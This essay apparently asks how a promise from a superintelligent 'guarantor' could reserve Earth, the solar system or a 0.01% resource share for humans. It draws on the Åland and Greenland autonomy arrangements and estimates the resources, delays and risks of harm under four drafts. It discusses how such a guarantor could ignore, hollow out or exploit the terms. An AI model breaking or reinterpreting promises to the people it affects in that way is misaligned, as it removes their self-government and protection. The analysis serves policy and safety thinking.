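Guaranteeing humans a fixed place takes the same amount from the guarantor however rich it becomes, while guaranteeing them a percentage takes more as the total grows. Reserving Earth would take the 1.8×10^17 watts of sunlight that fall on it. A 0.01% share would be 1.8×10^13 watts if the guarantor had only that sunlight, 4×10^22 watts if it had the Sun's whole output, and 4×10^42 watts if it had the output of every star within reach.

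Divided among ten billion people, the smallest of these shares is 1,800 watts each, less than a fifth of the sunlight needed to grow one person's food. A percentage therefore gives humans the least at the start, when they might depend on it most. Drafters could fix this by promising humans either Earth or 0.01% of the total, whichever is larger.

Finland pays Åland a percentage of state revenue, excluding new loans and several taxes. The rate is 0.45% in Finlex's newer translation of the law, and a later amendment raised it to 0.47%. The law requires a new rate if Finland changes its accounts in a way that affects the payment, and the two governments must review the rate at least every three years.

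Denmark pays Greenland a fixed sum, 3,439.6 million kroner a year at 2009 prices, which rises with prices and wages. Once Greenland earns more than 75 million kroner a year from minerals, Denmark cuts the payment by half of the excess. The payment would reach zero at about 6,950 million kroner of mineral revenue. A guarantor could similarly save resources by giving less as the reserve earned more, but humans would then keep only half of the revenue from each new mine.

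A guarantee that specifies only a percentage of resources doesn't secure the territory that self-government needs. Baum and Owe mention two novels that show the difference. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while digital intelligences run on hardware across the solar system. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, advanced AIs occupy Earth and the inner solar system and push humans further out. People in the second story might still receive 0.01% of everything, but they could hardly plan a city if the guarantor could move them whenever it wanted the site.

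A fixed place has the opposite drawback, since humans can't expand. Åland's law is a compromise. Its territory is fixed, but if Finland extends its jurisdiction further out to sea, Finland and Åland may agree to extend Åland's too. Baum and Owe leave the boundary of their reserve open, so it could be drawn either way.

### Earth alone or the whole solar system

Extending the reserve from Earth to the solar system sets aside little extra starlight. More is lost through delay if humans can veto industry near the Sun or stop ships from leaving.

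If humans had only Earth, those outside it would still need to owe them a few duties. Otherwise the guarantor could shade the planet, or overheat it with infrared from a swarm, without breaking its promise. The draft should state how much sunlight must reach Earth and how warm outsiders may make it. If somebody enforces these limits, humans lose little self-government by accepting them instead of a veto over the whole Sun.

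Åland has several narrow vetoes of this kind. Finland controls nuclear energy, but nobody may build or run a nuclear plant on the islands without the Åland government's consent. Finland also needs that consent to evacuate residents from Åland or to open a new merchant shipping lane there.

If the governments disagree about a shipping lane, the Åland Delegation decides. Each side chooses two members, and the Finnish president appoints the chair with the agreement of the speaker of the Åland Parliament. The law has no such tie-breaker for nuclear plants. That seems sensible, because Finland can build a plant elsewhere, while a ship may have no other good route.

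The same reasoning could apply to a reserve. Humans could have an absolute veto over moving Earth, since hardly anything outside the reserve depends on moving it. For projects that outsiders can't easily carry out elsewhere, the draft could set a deadline for an answer and name someone to decide if the two sides disagree.

If the draft leaves Mercury and a few launch sites to others, humans can't block expansion, and they give up any claim to the rest of the Sun's output, which is over two billion times what Earth receives. That limits how rich they can become but doesn't reduce their authority on Earth.

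If the guarantor needs a site on Earth, Åland is again a model. The islands must provide suitable land for Finland's regular administration, and if they don't, Finland may acquire it without their cooperation. The Åland Delegation settles disputes, and land that Finland no longer needs passes to Åland. Under a similar clause, humans would lose control of some land, but the guarantor would have to return it after use.

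### Forbidden acts and the right to leave

Forbidding a few acts and having the guarantor enforce the ban limits harm with the least sacrifice. The ban might cover torturing any mind that can suffer, owning such a mind, building weapons that could reach beyond the reserve, and running experiments that might destroy the surrounding space. Humans would lose some authority over law and technology but could still make most of their own mistakes.

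The list also needs rules about who applies it. The Finnish president may annul an Åland law only if the islands' parliament has exceeded its powers or the law relates to Finland's security. The president must first ask the Supreme Court for its opinion and has four months to act. A guarantor under similar rules couldn't strike down a school law years later because it had come to dislike the curriculum.

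But four months is too long in an emergency. In that time, a tortured mind running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience over 330 years of suffering. The guarantor would need to be able to stop a program at once and justify the decision afterwards.

Greenland's law has a procedure for settling disputes over authority that could be adapted for a reserve. The disputes go to a board with two members from each government and three Supreme Court judges, which may suspend a disputed decision while it deliberates. If the four government members can't agree, the judges decide. The weakness is that all three judges come from Denmark's Supreme Court. In a reserve, judges designed by the guarantor would offer humans little protection.

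A right of exit further reduces harm because people can leave abusive communities before anyone proves that a forbidden act took place. It would take few resources. If a billion people left and each needed 10 kilowatts elsewhere, the guarantor would have to supply 10^13 watts, or 0.006% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Human communities could no longer stop people from leaving, though they could still decide who enters.

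Greenland and Åland show two kinds of exit. Greenland's people can decide on independence by referendum, but they also need an agreement with Denmark and the consent of the Danish parliament. That exit is for the whole territory and doesn't help someone who wants to escape Greenland's own government. In Åland, Finland controls the rules on where people may live and move, so the islands' parliament can't forbid anyone to leave. A reserve's right of exit would likewise be safer in the promise itself than in a law that humans could repeal.

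### More minds and more people

Drafters could forbid humans to create digital minds, limit how many they create, or let them decide. An effective ban would prevent any torture of digital minds in the reserve, but it would also forgo as many as 4.5×10^15 digital minds on Earth, if each used 40 watts. Requiring creators to set aside enough resources for each new mind, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would avoid most of that loss and leave humans more authority than a ban would.

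As another safeguard, a reserve could make digital immigrants wait for some rights, as Åland does with people who move there from elsewhere in Finland. These newcomers normally have to live on the islands for five years and speak satisfactory Swedish before getting the right of domicile. Without it, they can't vote for the islands' parliament or buy land as freely as domiciled residents. A waiting period would do less to slow copying by residents, because a child in Åland gets domicile from a parent, and a copy might claim to be its original's child.

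If the reserve has a fixed size, population growth adds nothing to the guarantor's costs, but the people inside must share the same resources among more people. A population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would reach 18 trillion in about 750 years, when Earth's sunlight would provide just 10,000 watts per person. The residents would have to slow their growth before then, but they could decide how to do it.

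A promise to supply every human, however many there are, would take much more energy. If each person is owed 10 kilowatts and the population grows 1% a year, ten billion people and their descendants would be entitled to 0.01% of all reachable starlight after about 6,600 years. The guarantor could not deliver this, because no ship could have gone further than 6,600 light years by then.

Finland and Åland chose something in between. Under the newer text, the calculation of Åland's payment includes half of the change in the islands' share of the Finnish population since the end of 2020. If a reserve grew at half the rate of its population, the claim on 0.01% would arrive in 13,000 years instead of 6,600. This only postpones the problem, so a draft that lets the reserve grow also needs to set a maximum size.

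### Permanent or up for review

If a promise proves mistaken, less is lost when the guarantor can revise it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that every resource in the reserve would have done more good elsewhere. For a permanent 0.01% share, the expected loss is 10^-5 of the reachable starlight, as much as would be lost in a delay of 67,000 years. A review after a century could recover almost all of it if the resources were still within reach. For Earth's sunlight, the same review would save the equivalent of a delay of a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Reviews therefore matter for large shares, vetoes and rules about harm, but save almost nothing on Earth.

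Promises that must be renewed also give the guarantor regular chances to change its mind. If it must renew the promise every 20 years and has a 1% chance of refusing each time, humans have about a 60% chance of still governing themselves after 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance after 10,000 years.

Forethought favours laws that expire unless people renew them, especially for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as AI rights and the use of space resources. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right". One example of temporary terms is Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought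 thinks the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The comparison with Intelsat is limited because countries that disliked its permanent terms could have refused to sign, while humans who had lost their bargaining power might have to accept whatever the guarantor offered.

Forethought also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. That would be risky for humans, because a digital mind thinking a thousand times as fast as a person could do 20 years of thinking in about a week. A guarantor that controlled the computers could also bring the expiry date forward at any time.

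The effect of a review depends largely on what happens if the two sides can't agree. Under Jefferson's rule, the law lapses. Åland's autonomy law stays in force unless both parliaments agree to change it, with a two-thirds majority in Åland and the procedure for constitutional amendments in Finland. Even so, the present law replaced one from 1951, with the Åland Parliament's approval. According to Hankeikkuna (2026), the Finnish government's project register, a working group has proposed another new law that would keep the current division of powers.

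Greenland's guarantee is weaker. In a letter to the United Nations, Statsministeriet (2009) reported that the Danish and Greenlandic governments both thought Denmark repealing the self-government law on its own would go against that law's principles. The letter makes repeal embarrassing, but a government willing to accept that might still go ahead.

Drafters could combine these rules by letting humans' authority over Earth continue unless both sides agreed to end it, and letting any human veto over outsiders lapse after 20 years unless both sides renewed it. The guarantor would then lose little by making humans' authority over Earth permanent, and a mistaken veto would end by itself. Greenland's law also lists powers that the islanders can take over when they are ready to pay for them, though some require negotiation with Denmark first. Humans could similarly begin under custody on the riskiest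 matters and take them over later, without facing a review that might remove powers they already had.

The list of forbidden acts is harder to fit in. Suppose people discover that a common kind of game character can suffer. If adding the act of making it suffer to the list required the consent of two-thirds of a human parliament, people who enjoyed the games could block the change. If the guarantor could add to the list alone, it could eventually forbid anything. A mixed court might be the least bad option, but only if neither side could choose most of its judges.

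A guarantor can ignore even a perfect rule for amendments. Forethought thinks people could use advanced AI to make commitments that bind indefinitely, for instance by building the promise into the systems that carry it out. If that works, a permanent promise would offer real protection, but any mistake in it would be permanent too. Otherwise, a "permanent" promise is only a statement of what the guarantor currently intends to do.

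A permanent term can also protect the stronger party. On 22 September 2026, the leaders of Greenland, Denmark and the United States signed a security agreement, announced in Statsministeriet's *Aftale mellem Grønland, Danmark og USA* (2026). It allows the United States to expand its existing base and, once the parties settle the details, to open others. Krishnan (2026), in *U.S. Secures 'Permanent Control' of Greenland Security in New Arctic Deal*, reports that the agreement has no expiry date and would continue even if Greenland became independent, so the American bases would remain if Greenlanders chose to leave Denmark.

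### Four drafts compared

The table assumes ten billion people, 20 watts per digital mind and a guarantor that keeps its word. An (A) marks each further assumption. The shares use Ord's estimate of all the starlight within reach, and the first two delays use Greenblatt's rough guesses.

| Draft | Share set aside | Likely source of delay | Limit on possible harm | Decisions humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
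| Custody in a habitat | 2.5×10^-33, at 10 kilowatts per person (A) | Building the habitats: under a month (A) | The custodian stops all abuse (A) | Private choices that the custodian allows |
| Self-governed Earth with a right of exit and four forbidden acts | 4.5×10^-30 | Working around Earth: up to 7 years (A) | No more than 9×10^15 digital minds, and inspectors stop most torture (A) | Law, entry, reproduction, local resources and most technology |
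| Sovereign solar system with a veto over industry | 10^-20 | Starting industry at Alpha Centauri: 9 years if ships may leave (A), no limit if they may not | No more than 2×10^25 digital minds, with no inspectors (A) | All five matters, and whether anyone may use the Sun or planets |
| 0.01% share with no fixed place | 10^-4 | Dividing up the galaxies: none if ships leave first (A) | No more than 2×10^41 digital minds, with no inspectors (A) | How to spend the share, but law only where the guarantor provides territory (A) |

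The delay from a self-governed Earth would put up to 21 galaxies out of reach, compared with a fraction of one for the habitat. If the guarantor's industry could start on Mercury straight away, most of that difference would disappear. The sovereign solar system would lose about 26 galaxies if ships could leave, which is only slightly more than Earth. But it would allow two billion times as many digital victims, and nobody outside could help them.

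Guaranteeing humans a 0.01% share would mean giving up two million galaxies, and it is the only one of the four options in which the resources set aside matter more than a short delay. It might also leave humans with less authority than the self-governed Earth option, because the guarantor could demolish Earth and give them distant stars instead. Adding Earth to the share would solve this and take almost no extra resources.

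If losses are measured as a share of the total, the first three drafts are about equally good, as long as ships can leave. Inspection matters much more to someone who counts every victim, and that person could prefer an inspected solar system to an uninspected Earth.

### How a draft fails

Exceptions can be so broad that self-government becomes custody. The warning signs in the text are open-ended lists and exceptions that the guarantor alone interprets. For example, in the 2026 agreement on Greenland, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, "particularly sensitive" covers any sector determined to be sensitive, with critical infrastructure and resource extraction only as examples. The definition doesn't specify who decides, and it could cover almost any business.

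According to Krishnan, investors from outside NATO need written approval from Greenland, Denmark and the United States to invest in sensitive sectors. Greenland took over its minerals in 2010, but it can no longer accept a Chinese investor in a sensitive mine unless the other two agree. This is far from custody, since Greenland can refuse any such investor itself and still controls its schools, hospitals and taxes. The same wording in a promise from a superintelligence could be much more dangerous, because almost anything humans built might count as sensitive.

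People would notice when the two sides described the same promise differently. The Indian Express' *Trump says US has ‘permanent control’ over Greenland security* (2026) reports that President Trump said the Greenland agreement gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs", while Denmark's prime minister stressed Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The article, published before the agreement's full text was public, adds that the United States already had broad military access under a 1951 agreement, so Trump's description may overstate the change. In a reserve, it would be useful to count how often the guarantor annulled human laws and how often parliament dropped a bill because it expected to lose.

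A veto can also lead to far larger losses than its drafters realise. The sovereign solar system in the table costs nine years if "industry" means mining and power stations. If "industry" also covers launches, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans refuse them forever, the expected loss is a thousandth of everything within reach. That is ten times the 0.01% share, although the reserve contains only one star.

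Readers can find such a veto by looking for words like "consent" and "mutual agreement" and asking what happens if consent never comes. Under the Greenland agreement, the parties must agree on the details of any further American base. If they haven't agreed within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the clause provides no further step. That is reasonable for negotiating over a base, but in a promise about space it could hide an endless delay. The sign would be a growing number of requests that nobody had approved or refused. Before signing, the parties could at least estimate the longest likely delay and the chance of a permanent refusal.

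A generous share may come with no means of enforcing it. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds than to find an arrangement that stops one side from later trampling the other. Such a draft would promise humans 0.01% without saying what the total is, who measures it, when humans receive their share or who rules on their complaints. In practice, the guarantor would announce the total without letting anyone check it, and humans would receive their share late or in galaxies that nobody else wanted.

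Better drafting can fix some of these problems. Humans could receive territory at the start instead of a claim on future wealth, and the right to inspect the accounts. But neither would help if the guarantor took the territory back. Enforcement would need either somebody able to resist the guarantor, such as a rival of similar strength, or a guarantor whose design made it keep its promises.

The guarantor must also be able to hold off others. Greenland's self-government law binds Denmark, not the United States. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Dänemark ratifiziert Trump-Abkommen über Grönland* reports that Trump had repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland and had not ruled out military force or economic sanctions. Greenland's parliament approved the security agreement by 16 votes to none with seven abstentions, as Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov (2026) report in *Greenland approves security deal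 with Denmark and U.S. following months of Trump pressure*, and Denmark's approved it by 109 to none. Both parliaments voted freely, but after months of threats from a country that neither could have fought off.
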